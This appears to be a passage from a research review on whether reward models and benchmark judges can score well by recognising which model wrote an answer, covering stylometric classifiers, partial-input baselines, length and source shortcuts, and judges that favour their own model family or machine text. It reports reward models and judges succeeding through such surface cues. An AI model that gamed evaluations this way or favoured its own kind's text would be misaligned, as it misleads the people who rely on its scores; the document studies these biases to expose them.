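These were fairly small models from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to detect. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, used logistic regression on 14 features, such as vocabulary range, punctuation and sentence length. From a collection of about 5,000 human texts and 40,000 texts by eight open models, they repeatedly drew equal numbers of human and machine texts, trained on 80% of them and tested on the rest. The classifier was right 91.7% of the time overall, but results varied widely by model:

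| Writer compared with people | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.6% |

In all four families of open models, the larger model was harder to detect, although the difference was tiny for Gemma. Fourteen features leave out most of what is in a text, so larger models may still write differently from people in other ways, and a neural classifier might detect them easily.

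Shan and colleagues also had language models edit human texts. The same 14 features separated the edited texts from human texts with an AUC of only 0.80, but from texts that a model had written from scratch with an AUC of 0.98. In RewardMATH, the correct answers are human solutions that GPT-4 rewrote, while models wrote the wrong answers from scratch, so the two may be distinguishable even where GPT-4 wrote both. However, the study used ordinary prose, and writing out the missing steps of a proof changes a text much more than fixing its grammar.

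### One language model against another

In most pairs in newer benchmarks, language models wrote both answers. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected answers to the same prompts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a neural classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on 1,000 more. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time. Classifiers trained to distinguish only two of the models were right between 97.2% and 99.9% of the time.

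They then altered the answers to see which cues mattered, training a new classifier for each kind of alteration:

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy (chance is 20%) |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
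| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

The models clearly differ in which words they use, since shuffling the words barely reduced the classifiers' accuracy. They also differ in what they say, or translation into Chinese would have hidden the source much more. These figures measure how much information about the source remains in the altered text. They don't show that a detector trained on ordinary answers would recognise a translated one, because each classifier was trained and tested on text altered in the same way.

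Accuracy was lower in a more recent study, *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026). Its classifier had to choose among eight models from different families, so chance was 12.5%. It scored 81.4% on the original answers and 71.9% on full paraphrases. It still scored 55.9% when the researchers also trimmed the beginnings and ends of the paraphrases and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. They used a simpler classifier and far less data (799 prompts) than Sun and colleagues, which probably explains much of the difference.

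The classifier identified the writer of 95.3% of arguments and pieces of advice, but only 35.9% of texts in which the model had to rewrite a given passage. A writer has fewer choices when the task fixes the content. Source cues should therefore be strongest in open-ended chat pairs and weakest in pairs like RewardBench's code examples, where the two programs are nearly identical.

Choosing two models from the same family reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Sun and colleagues distinguished between pairs of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes 63% to 86% of the time. Modarres and colleagues got 61% to 72% for pairs of Llama models, but 94% for two versions of Mistral Small. Only answers from a single model were hard to separate. When Sun and colleagues varied the method for selecting each word in Llama 3.1 8B's answers, such as always taking the most probable word or adding randomness,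 their classifier told any two methods apart at most 60% of the time.

A classifier may also attribute a new writer's text to a writer from its training data. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. A reward model that had learned to favour ChatGPT's style might also favour Grok's answers to some extent.

Comparing two answers to the same prompt could make detection easier still. Modarres and colleagues represented each answer as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures much of a text's meaning, and identified the writer 66.0% of the time. When they subtracted the average embedding of all eight models' answers to that prompt, accuracy rose to 83.8%. This removes what the answers have in common, so each writer's habits stand out more. Something similar happens on a reward benchmark, because only the difference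 between the two answers' scores counts.

### When one model writes every preferred answer

In RewardBench's AlpacaEval subsets, one model wrote all the preferred answers and another wrote all the rejected ones. Some developers make training data the same way, with a larger model writing every preferred answer and a smaller one writing every rejected answer. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) worked out how this affects features unrelated to quality. They studied training data for direct preference optimization, but the same arithmetic applies to a benchmark.

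Take any feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. Let $p_c$ be the share of the preferred writer's answers that have it, and $p_r$ the share of the rejected writer's answers. A rule that looks only at this feature, guesses when both answers have it or neither does, and otherwise chooses in whichever direction works better, gets

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

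This is the paper's first proposition. If the preferred writer uses lists 80% of the time and the rejected writer 20%, only the preferred answer has a list in 64% of pairs, and only the rejected answer has one in 4%. A rule that picks the answer with a list, and guesses when both or neither have one, is right in the 64% and in half of the remaining 32%, or 80% of pairs overall. Collecting more pairs from the same writers wouldn't lower that accuracy, because they would still differ in how often they use lists.

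An average over the whole dataset can hide differences in style that reveal who wrote an answer. Suppose the preferred writer uses more lists than the other when giving advice but fewer when doing mathematics. The two differences could cancel out in the average, but a reward model also receives the prompt, so it could use a different rule for each subject.

The second proposition covers pairs whose writers come from a pool of models. Accuracy then depends on the average difference:

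$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\big|\,\text{average of } (p_c - p_r)\,\big|$$

If the writer who likes lists wrote the preferred answer in 60% of pairs and the rejected one in 40%, the average difference would be 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the list rule's accuracy would fall from 80% to 56%. If the feature is unrelated to quality across the pool, the average difference is zero and the rule does no better than guessing.

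Curci and colleagues point out that if better models also tend to write longer answers, length will still predict the label however many models are in the pool. This exception probably applies to reward benchmarks, since many of them take their good answers from strong models and their bad answers from weak ones.

In their data, Qwen3-4B's answers were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs. For OLMo 2, the larger model's answers were longer in fewer than half of pairs. The researchers also tested 11 other features on school mathematics problems, such as bold text, numbered lists and the symbols that mark a final answer. For two OLMo 2 models whose answers differed little in length, logistic regression on these features separated preferred from rejected answers with an AUC of 0.83, without checking any of the mathematics. For another pair of models, which they chose as an extreme case,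 the AUC was 1.00.

They also found signs that models in training use these shortcuts. During training, models ranked the preferred answer higher about 27 percentage points more often on single-pair data than on data from many models, but they improved less on tests of ability. Some of the 27-point gap may instead come from the language-model judge that chose the preferred answers in the many-model data, since inconsistent choices would make those labels harder to learn. A fairer comparison used data from nine models without a judge. Three of the four models they trained this way improved more on average than with single-pair data, though one of the three gained only slightly.

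### When the same model writes both answers

In *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Gemini-3-Flash wrote both answers in all 2,830 pairs. Its prompt for the preferred answer included a list of what a particular user wanted, and its prompt for the rejected answer included instructions to avoid those things. Because the same model wrote both answers, source can't predict which one is preferred, so any success by a style classifier must come from something else.

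Logistic regression was trained on 80% of the users and tested on the rest. Each user has only one question, so the test prompts are also new.

| What the classifier used | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 function words | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Five measures of length, vocabulary and punctuation | 62.4% | 63.3% | 64.9% |

Ma and colleagues correctly conclude that style can't reliably recover the label, and these figures are much lower than the ones for pairs with different writers. But 65% is still well above chance, since each test set had at least 150 pairs and a classifier that was only guessing would rarely reach even 60%. The classifier may beat chance simply because answering a user's needs and avoiding them call for different small words, such as "you" and "your".

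At 65%, the style classifiers are not far behind the reward models that the benchmark is meant to test. The best reward model, Gemini-3-Flash acting as a judge, got 75.9% on its best topic, and many scored between 60% and 70%.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. From the description, the classifiers seem to have labelled answers one at a time, while reward models choose between two. If a classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width, 65% accuracy on single answers corresponds to about 71% on pairs. In the Arts topic, where the classifier using function words reached 65.0%, only Gemini-3-Flash scored above that 71%. However, the classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on the benchmark's own pairs, and similar accuracy doesn't mean that reward models use the same cues.

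Ma and colleagues tested this more directly by having another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, paraphrase every answer. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, so the exact wording probably decided few pairs. But paraphrasing removes only some of a writer's style, as the tests on model identification showed, and a style classifier trained on the paraphrases might still have beaten chance. The small change is also hard to interpret because Skywork-V2-8B's starting accuracy averages 62.0% in this comparison but about 68.5% in the main results, an unexplained gap of more than six points.

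### Recovering the source and using it

A score can identify the source of an answer almost perfectly and still predict people's preferences poorly. Yuan and colleagues built such a score by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human answers and measuring how much more probable each text became. The score ranked the human answer above the machine's in nearly every pair. On 5,000 comparisons from each of three datasets of human preferences, it agreed only weakly with people's choices. Among answers of similar length, agreement fell to chance or below.

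Those comparisons were between two machine answers or two human ones, so we can't use them to test whether people prefer human writing. They also involved people's choices, not reward models' scores. But they show that we can't assume a feature predicts preference just because it identifies the source.

If a classifier can identify the source of an answer with an AUC of 0.99, the text contains cues to who wrote it, but we have to examine a reward model's own scores to learn how much those cues affect them.

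## Predicting the preferred answer without judging it

Even if the text reveals who wrote an answer, that information helps on a benchmark only if the labels correlate with authorship. Premise 3 of the source-detection argument is that someone can predict the labels without judging the answers. Researchers test this with partial-input baselines, which are predictors that receive only part of the input. If such a baseline does well, a high score on the benchmark is weak evidence of good judgment.

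### Hypothesis-only tests

The method comes from natural language inference (NLI). An NLI example pairs a context sentence with a second sentence, the hypothesis, and the task is to say whether the hypothesis follows from the context, contradicts it, or does neither. For SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 examples, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels.

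Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the photo captions they were meant to be judged against. "The man is asleep" may be true of one photo and false of another, so the classifier should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time. It was right 67.0% of the time. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, where the most common label is right about 35% of the time.

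The workers' shortcuts had left clues. A quick way to contradict a caption is to add "nobody" or "never", or to write that someone in the photo is sleeping. Many captions described dogs, so "cat" became a sign of contradiction too. To write something that might or might not be true, workers often added a reason for what was happening, which made those hypotheses longer.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran a similar test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). Their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and it reached 69.0% on SNLI. On one dataset it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system, which read both sentences.

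Poliak and colleagues also describe an earlier result that is closer to a reward benchmark. In the Story Cloze task, a model reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings. Other researchers got the best score at the time by ignoring the story and training a classifier on the writing style of the endings.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well when language models write the hypotheses instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked much better on other models' hypotheses than on the human-written ones in SNLI, so the models probably leave similar clues.

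To see whether full NLI systems were relying on such clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three systems scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that the systems relied heavily on the clues. However, some of the hard examples may be difficult for reasons other than a lack of clues, and the hard examples may contain clues of their own. For example, if we removed every contradiction containing the word "no", "no" would become a sign that the hypothesis is not a contradiction.

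### Three kinds of partial input

We can hide more than one part of the input on a reward benchmark. The table uses the earlier question about a shirt that costs $80 after a 20% discount, along with its polished wrong answer.

| What the predictor receives | In the shirt example | What could make it succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about each answer | Who wrote it and how many words it has | Labels that follow source or length |
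| The answers without the prompt | "To undo a 20% discount, we add 20% back. Since 20% of 80 is 16, the original price was 96 dollars." | Source cues, other habits of style, or noticing the mistake |
| The prompt and the start of each answer | "To undo a 20% discount, we add 20% back." | The same things, if they appear early enough |

Anyone who understands percentages can see that this answer is wrong without reading the question, because adding 20% back does not undo a 20% discount. A predictor that sees only the answers might therefore be doing what the benchmark is supposed to measure. It would have more trouble with the terse answers, because "96 dollars" can't be judged without the question.

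The same problem exists in NLI. Poliak and colleagues quote the hypothesis that humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes, and a reader who knows some biology could guess that the missing context supports it. They accept that such knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language, though it goes against the spirit of the task. They object instead to statistical quirks of the dataset.

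Only a content-blind probe, which never sees the text, rules out judgment altogether.

### Removing the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, deleted the question from the input of several reward models for mathematics, or replaced it with the question from a different problem. They used the reward models for best-of-N sampling and checked the final answer of each chosen solution. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four sets of problems.

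| Solutions by | Reward model | One solution, no selection | With the question | Without the question | With the wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (16 solutions) | Skywork PRM 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (16 solutions) | Skywork PRM 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (8 solutions) | Llama 3.1 8B, scoring whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
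| Llama 3.2 1B (8 solutions) | Llama 3.1 8B, scoring each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Removing the question made little difference for the Qwen solutions, but the reward models had raised accuracy there by only two or three points even with it. The Llama solutions are a better test. Selection by the first Llama reward model raised accuracy by 10.4 points with the question and by 7.4 without it. That three-point drop is more than the "minimal impact" that Xu and colleagues describe, although most of the gain remained.

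They also found that deleting the question generally changed a solution's score less than deleting half of its steps did, and much less than keeping only the final answer. They conclude that reward models' scores depend mainly on whether a solution is coherent, and less on whether it solves the problem.

The reward model can't have been detecting who wrote each solution, because the same language model wrote all the competing solutions to a problem. It must have used something else in the text, such as a calculation that didn't add up or a solution that trailed off. Solutions also tend to repeat the important numbers from the question, which would let a reward model do much of the checking without seeing the question. A reward model that scores well without the prompt could be relying on cues about who wrote the answer, but we would need other evidence to say so.

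### Replacing the question

Other experiments seem to show that reward models' scores depend heavily on the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, took chat answers from HelpSteer2 and scored each one with its own prompt and with each of four randomly chosen prompts. For the seven reward models in their main results, the answer's own prompt produced the highest of the five scores for 88% to 99% of answers, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

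Some prompts might get high scores whatever the answer, so the researchers repeated the test with the same polite, empty reply in place of every answer. The original prompt then won 19% to 21% of the time. The reward models must have been responding to the match between prompt and answer.

The two sets of results are compatible, partly because a missing prompt is different from a wrong one. An explanation of tides is a terrible answer to a question about autumn leaves, but it may look like a good answer when no question is shown. Xu and colleagues found the same difference. The Llama reward models kept most of their benefit without the question but lost all of it with the wrong question.

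The two papers also measured different things. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared scores for one answer under different prompts, whereas a benchmark compares two answers under one prompt. Suppose a right answer scores 5 and a wrong one 3 with their own prompt, and 1 and −1 with a random prompt. Each answer scores 4 points higher with its own prompt, but the right answer leads by 2 in both cases. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that a change that affects every answer to a prompt equally can't alter comparisons between them. Both answers in a benchmark pair are usually on topic, so a reward model that detected only whether an answer was on topic would usually do no better than chance.

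That can't be the whole explanation. With the wrong question, the Llama reward models chose no better than chance, so their scores for right and wrong solutions can't all have fallen by the same amount. The kind of text probably also matters. A worked math solution contains much of the evidence needed to check it, while the quality of a chat answer may depend more on what the user asked for.

### Cutting answers short

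A reward model may not need the rest of an answer if the opening is enough to predict the label. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Shallow Preference Signals*. They trained small reward models on preference data with only the first part of each answer kept, then measured the models' scores on the first RewardBench.

| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
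|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% |
| SHP (answers written by people) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 67.1% |

Removing half of every answer barely worsened the results, and with the RLHFlow data it improved them. SHP contains only human answers, so the way language models write isn't the only explanation.

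Large changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the totals. With the Skywork data, training on the first 40% of each answer lowered the Chat score from 80.7% to 70.4% and raised the Reasoning score from 70.4% to 81.0%. With RLHFlow, training on the first half raised Reasoning from 59.8% to 83.7%. It seems unlikely that training on less of each answer made a reward model so much better at reasoning.

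A change in how the model scores human-written solutions could explain the jump. The mathematics pairs make up half of the Reasoning score, and people wrote every correct solution in them. If truncated training removed a preference for long machine-written solutions, the score could rise by this much without any improvement in mathematics. Qi and colleagues report Reasoning as a single number, so we can't tell whether the gain came from mathematics or code. They also give only one result for each setting, and some of the variation may be due to chance.

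Training these reward models on partial answers is different from hiding part of each answer during the test. Qi and colleagues tested the effect of hiding text more directly by using a language model trained with direct preference optimization to score truncated pairs of answers from the Skywork data. Its choices matched the labels more often as it received more of each answer, but agreement was already high when it had received only a small part. On the UltraFeedback data, reward models trained on the first tenth of each answer averaged 70.5% test accuracy, compared with 88% for full answers.

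The opening of an answer can contain a lot of legitimate evidence about its quality. A refusal is usually obvious from the first sentence, and the polished wrong answer about the shirt also goes wrong in its first sentence. But openings also contain stock phrases that can identify particular language models. Success with truncated answers is therefore as ambiguous as success without the prompt. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated answers may improve benchmark scores while moving models further from what people value.

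### Predicting preferences from source and length alone

The clearest test of premise 3 comes from EmoPrefer, a benchmark about emotions in videos. An annotator watches a clip, reads two machine-written descriptions of the emotions in it, and chooses the more accurate one. A judge model then has to predict that choice from the video, its sound and the two descriptions. In *Style over Substance* (July 2026), Yang, Ma and colleagues asked how well a predictor could do without any of these inputs.

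They used the second version of the dataset, which has 2,096 pairs with one annotator each. After they removed 471 pairs that the annotators had called equal, 1,625 remained. Seven systems wrote the descriptions, and the two in a pair always came from different systems.

The content-blind probe was a logistic regression on 18 numbers. Four encoded the lengths of the two descriptions, and the other 14 indicated which system wrote each one. Yang and colleagues compared the probe with judges they had trained from 7-billion-parameter models on the same data. They trained and tested every predictor on separate parts of the data.

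The scores are weighted F1, which differs from accuracy. There are two possible labels, "first description" and "second description". For each label, precision $P$ is the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the pairs with that label that the model finds. F1 combines them, and the weighted score averages the two F1 values according to how many pairs have each label:

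$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad \text{weighted F1} = \frac{n_A F_A + n_B F_B}{n_A + n_B}$$

In this dataset, annotators preferred the description in one position 1,000 times and in the other 625 times. Always choosing the more frequently preferred position would give an accuracy of 61.5% but a weighted F1 of only 46.9, because the F1 for the other position would be zero. Flipping a coin would give a weighted F1 of about 51. F1 and accuracy are usually close for predictors that choose both positions reasonably often.

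| Predictor | All 1,625 pairs | 310 pairs of similar length | 552 conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Source only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Source and length | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Trained judge: text only | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Trained judge: text, video and sound | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
| Untrained judge: text, video and sound | 64.3 | 64.8 | 36.5 |

The probe scored 65.8 without using the text of the descriptions or any video frames. The trained audio-visual judge scored 66.8, and each figure has an uncertainty of about ±2.5 points. Source accounted for most of the probe's score, since adding length gained only 0.3 points. The probe was also within about a point of the trained judges on the 310 pairs whose descriptions differed in length by less than 15%, where length can't explain the result.

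Source helps predict the preferred description here because the systems' success rates ranged from 32% to 79%. The system with the higher success rate wrote the preferred description in 66% of pairs, so source-label alignment is 66%. That is far below the 100% in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, but it was enough for the probe to match the trained judges.

Yang and colleagues then checked whether the probe depended on source. When they shuffled the source labels at random, the source-only probe fell to 47.3, about the level of a rule that always picks one position. The probe that used both source and length reversed its choice in 45% of pairs when they swapped the two sources within each test pair, and in 32% when they swapped the lengths. These checks make it unlikely that the probe succeeded through some accident of the setup, but they are not evidence about the judges.

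### The conflicting pairs

The judges are not told which system wrote each description, but they could work it out from the text. A classifier that only counted words identified the source 99.5% of the time (chance is 14.3%).

Similar totals aren't enough to show that the judges did this. If two predictors are each right about 66% of the time, they could both be right on as few as 32% of the pairs. The 552 conflicting pairs, where the annotator chose the system that usually loses, are more informative. A judge that ignored the source and could not tell which description was better would score about 50% on them. The trained text judge scored 20.4% and the audio-visual judge 27.5%. The trained judges chose the usual winner on 63% to 80% of these pairs.

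An untrained judge, Qwen2.5-Omni, did the same on 64% of conflicting pairs. It was never given EmoPrefer's labels, so it can't have learned from them which systems tend to win. Yang and colleagues infer that it shares the annotators' stylistic preference, but the judge and the annotators may instead have found the same systems more accurate.

If we treat the F1 scores as rough accuracies, the trained audio-visual judge chose the usual winner in about 87% of aligned pairs and 72% of conflicting ones. A judge that used only source should have chosen the usual winner about equally often in both. The difference suggests that the judge also responded to something else that mattered to the annotators. But the conflicting pairs may more often involve two systems with similar success rates, where a preference based on source would be weaker.

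The low scores on conflicting pairs could also come partly from annotators' mistakes. Suppose the usual winner's description is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators pick the worse description in a random 20% of pairs. Then 32% of pairs would be conflicting, close to the actual 34%. Half of those would be mistakes, so even a perfect judge would agree with the annotators on only half of them. The trained judges scored well below that, so mistakes at this rate wouldn't fully explain their results, though a higher rate might.

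The first version of EmoPrefer kept only pairs on which three annotators agreed, which should have removed many mistakes. Predicting the preferred answer from its source alone still scored 79.7, and so did predicting it from length alone, so requiring unanimous labels didn't remove the shortcut. This version included only two systems, which makes it hard to compare with the second.

### Trying to remove the shortcut

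Yang and colleagues also tested what a judge could do without source and length. They trained a reward model that added separate scores for content, length and the source's success rate. During training, a penalty discouraged the content score from correlating with length or success rate. They then compared descriptions using only the content score.

For the text-only model, the content part scored 50.5 on all pairs and 52.9 on the conflicting ones, which is close to chance. The same model without the penalty scored 61.3 on all pairs. The audio-visual version fell from 58.2 to 46.2. It scored 58.4 on the conflicting pairs, but Yang and colleagues attribute this to a new bias against the usual winner, which it chose in only 42.4% of those pairs.

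If the more successful systems do describe emotions better, then penalizing correlation with success also removes some evidence of quality, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that their results do not show that people's preferences are inherently about style or that the descriptions contain no information about emotions, and that stronger models or new annotations might lead to different results.

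Premise 3 still holds on EmoPrefer, because anyone with the authorship records can match the trained judges' scores without judging the answers. A score of 66 or 67 is therefore weak evidence that a judge can assess answers. A better judge could still score higher, and one that scored 85 would have to be using more than source and length.

### Surface patterns in RewardBench 2

EmoPrefer covers one unusual task. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, looked for shortcuts in RewardBench 2, which draws its answers from many models. They had a language model read examples without their labels, suggest surface patterns such as "the answer has more than three bullet points", and write each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false. They kept a pattern if it was associated with preferred or rejected answers in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

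| Subset | Surviving patterns | Example | Associated with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Safety | 61 | A request for personal information, and a refusal phrase | Preferred | 161 |
| Mathematics | 4 | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | Section headings | Preferred | 2.8 |
| Ties (several acceptable answers) | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |
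| Precise instruction following | 0 | None | None | None |

The odds ratio is the odds of a label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent. In Focus, 82% of answers with more than 300 words were on the rejected side, which is not far above the share of all answers that are wrong, about three quarters. But the odds ratio implies that only about 42% of the shorter answers were on the rejected side, so a shorter answer was more likely than not to be the preferred one.

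Some of the patterns are not shortcuts. When a user asks for someone's personal information, refusing is usually right, and a reward model should prefer it. In Ties, the names of the Harry Potter school houses were associated with preferred answers. Ravuru and Srivastava treat this as noise specific to one topic, but the names may be the correct answers to one of the questions. The step-by-step phrase in mathematics is more suspicious because it has nothing to do with whether the solution is right. It could be a phrase that one of the models that wrote the answers tends to use, but the study did not look at authorship.

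Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward models on these patterns, so we don't know whether reward models use them. For NLI, they did test two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on MultiNLI. They edited examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, then measured how much the model's confidence in the label associated with that pattern fell. Of ten patterns in the data, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Because both models had trained on the same dataset, the dataset alone could not have shown which patterns each would use. Srikanth and Rudinger's warning about partial-input baselines applies to these patterns too.

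### When a baseline fails

None of the 95 candidate patterns survived in RewardBench 2's subset for precise instruction following. This is encouraging, but Ravuru and Srivastava say they can't tell whether the subset has no surface clues or has clues their method can't express. Their patterns must be short pieces of code, which excludes most of what makes a writer's style recognisable.

A baseline may also fail because the predictor is too weak. Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier scored 49.95% on one dataset, no better than always guessing the most common label. The dataset replaces a pronoun with one of the two nouns it might refer to, as in "The chair didn't fit through the door because the chair was too wide" and "because the door was too wide". A person can tell which version makes sense without seeing the original sentence, so the hypothesis contained enough information,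 but the 2018 classifier couldn't use it.

A predictor that sees only part of the input can miss clues that depend on the rest, as Feng and colleagues warned. In the MultiNLI results, the patterns with the largest effects on BERT included three that measured how many words the context and the hypothesis shared. Editing the text to remove these patterns lowered BERT's confidence that the hypothesis followed from the context by 11 to 15 percentage points, while removing negative words lowered its confidence in contradiction by about 8 points. A hypothesis-only baseline can detect negative words but not shared words, because it never sees the context. On a reward benchmark, a baseline without the prompt would similarly miss a reward model's preference for answers that repeat the user's wording, even if one of the writers did this much more than the other.

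## Whether reward models respond to who wrote the answer

Premise 4 of the source-detection argument is that reward models respond to who wrote an answer, and only their own scores can show that. The EmoPrefer judges tend to choose the system that usually wins, even in conflicting pairs, but even this evidence is ambiguous because that system may describe emotions better.

The clearest evidence that a reward model responds to who wrote an answer would be a score that changes with the writer while the quality of the answer stays the same. Two writers rarely produce equally good answers, so researchers usually have to adjust for quality. They can compare how several reward models score the same answers, or check the scores against people's choices.

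It also matters which source a reward model favours:

| What it favours | Example |
|---|---|
| Its own text | A language model acting as a judge prefers answers that it wrote |
| Its model family's text | A reward model built from Llama prefers Llama's answers |
| Machine text in general | A reward model prefers any language model's answer to a person's |
| Familiar text | A reward model prefers answers by models that usually won in its training data |

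When language models wrote both answers, a preference for machine text doesn't affect which one scores higher, but a preference for one model family could decide many such pairs. An ordinary reward model outputs only a number, so it has no text of its own to favour. Strictly speaking, self-preference therefore applies only to judges, which are language models prompted to compare or rate answers.

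### Adjusting for unequal quality

Suppose a developer builds one reward model from language model A and another from language model B, and both reward models score answers written by A and by B. A simple description of the average scores is

$$s_{jk} = g_j + q_k + b_{jk}$$

Here $s_{jk}$ is the average score that reward model $j$ gives to writer $k$'s answers. The term $g_j$ is how generous that reward model is overall, $q_k$ is the quality of the writer's answers, and $b_{jk}$ is any extra credit that this reward model gives this writer. If A's answers are better, both reward models should score them higher. What we want to know is how much more reward model A favours A's answers than reward model B does:

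$$(s_{AA} - s_{AB}) - (s_{BA} - s_{BB}) = (b_{AA} - b_{AB}) - (b_{BA} - b_{BB})$$

Comparing the gap each reward model leaves between A's and B's answers cancels out both the reward models' overall scoring levels and the quality of the answers. Suppose reward model A gives A's answers 6 and B's answers 5, while reward model B gives both sets 4. The gap is 1 point for reward model A and 0 for reward model B. This difference can't come from the quality of A's answers, because better answers would have raised both reward models' scores.

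This method can't detect a bonus that every reward model shares. If both models gave machine text two points more than human text of the same quality, the calculation would count those points as quality. Testing for a bonus for machine text in general requires another standard, such as which answers people choose.

### A preference for the base model's answers

In an appendix to their RewardBench 2 paper, Malik and colleagues collected answers from eight language models to 977 prompts and scored them with reward models built from Tülu, Llama and Qwen models. Reward models use different scales, so the researchers converted each one's scores for a prompt into ranks, then averaged the ranks over all prompts.

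Each group of reward models ranked answers from its own base model, or from the same family, higher than the other groups did. Malik and colleagues call the preference slight but statistically significant, and they show its size only in a plot. Some of the eight models wrote better answers than others, but that doesn't explain the preference, because every reward model ranked the same answers.

The reward models' training data had a separate effect. Reward models trained on Tülu's preference data ranked Tülu's answers higher than did reward models trained on another dataset, Skywork. The Tülu data included answers by a Tülu model, and Tülu's developers had also used it to train one of the later versions. The preference for the base model's answers remained when the researchers compared only reward models trained on the same data.

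A reward model could show this preference without recognising the writer. One built from Llama may have inherited a preference for the level of detail in Llama's answers, and it would then give the same credit to anyone who wrote that way. But the scores still depend on something that varies with the source and that other reward models don't treat as quality. A slight preference would mostly affect pairs of answers with close scores. It could still give one family's reward models an unfair advantage if models from that family wrote most of a benchmark's preferred answers, which is partly why Malik and colleagues drew on many models.

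### Human and machine writing

Some reward models tend to score machine-written text above human text. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024), a paper on detecting machine-written text, used a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score stories by people and by GPT-4. A randomly chosen GPT-4 story scored higher than a randomly chosen human one 92.8% of the time. The average across stories, news and biomedical text was 79.0%, which implies an average of about 72% for news and biomedical text. Three other reward models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, also tended to score machine-written stories higher.

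Lee and colleagues then turned the reward model into a detector by training it to score machine text even higher. They also had a language model rephrase half of each human text, and trained the reward model to score these mixtures between human and machine text. The average for GPT-4 rose from 79.0% to 97.9%, but only the 79.0% describes how an ordinary reward model behaves.

Lee and colleagues argue that chat models score higher than people because developers train chat models to write what people prefer and reward models to predict what people prefer. If they are right, readers might prefer the machine's stories, but we can't tell from the scores because the study did not hold quality fixed. The gap was smaller for biomedical text, which experts had written. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because developers train chat models more on everyday writing than on expert writing, but the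 experts may also have written better than the storytellers.

On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, a preference for machine text would lower a reward model's score.

In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) gave language-model judges two descriptions of the same product, one from an online shop and one by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and asked which product to recommend. In a second experiment, the judges saw a human and a machine abstract for the same scientific paper and chose which "paper" to include in a literature review. As a check on quality, the researchers gave research assistants similar choices without telling them who had written each text.

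| Machine text | Judges choosing it (average of eight) | People choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions by GPT-3.5 | 67% | 34% |
| Product descriptions by GPT-4 | 83% | 30% |
| Abstracts by GPT-3.5 | 58% | 53% |
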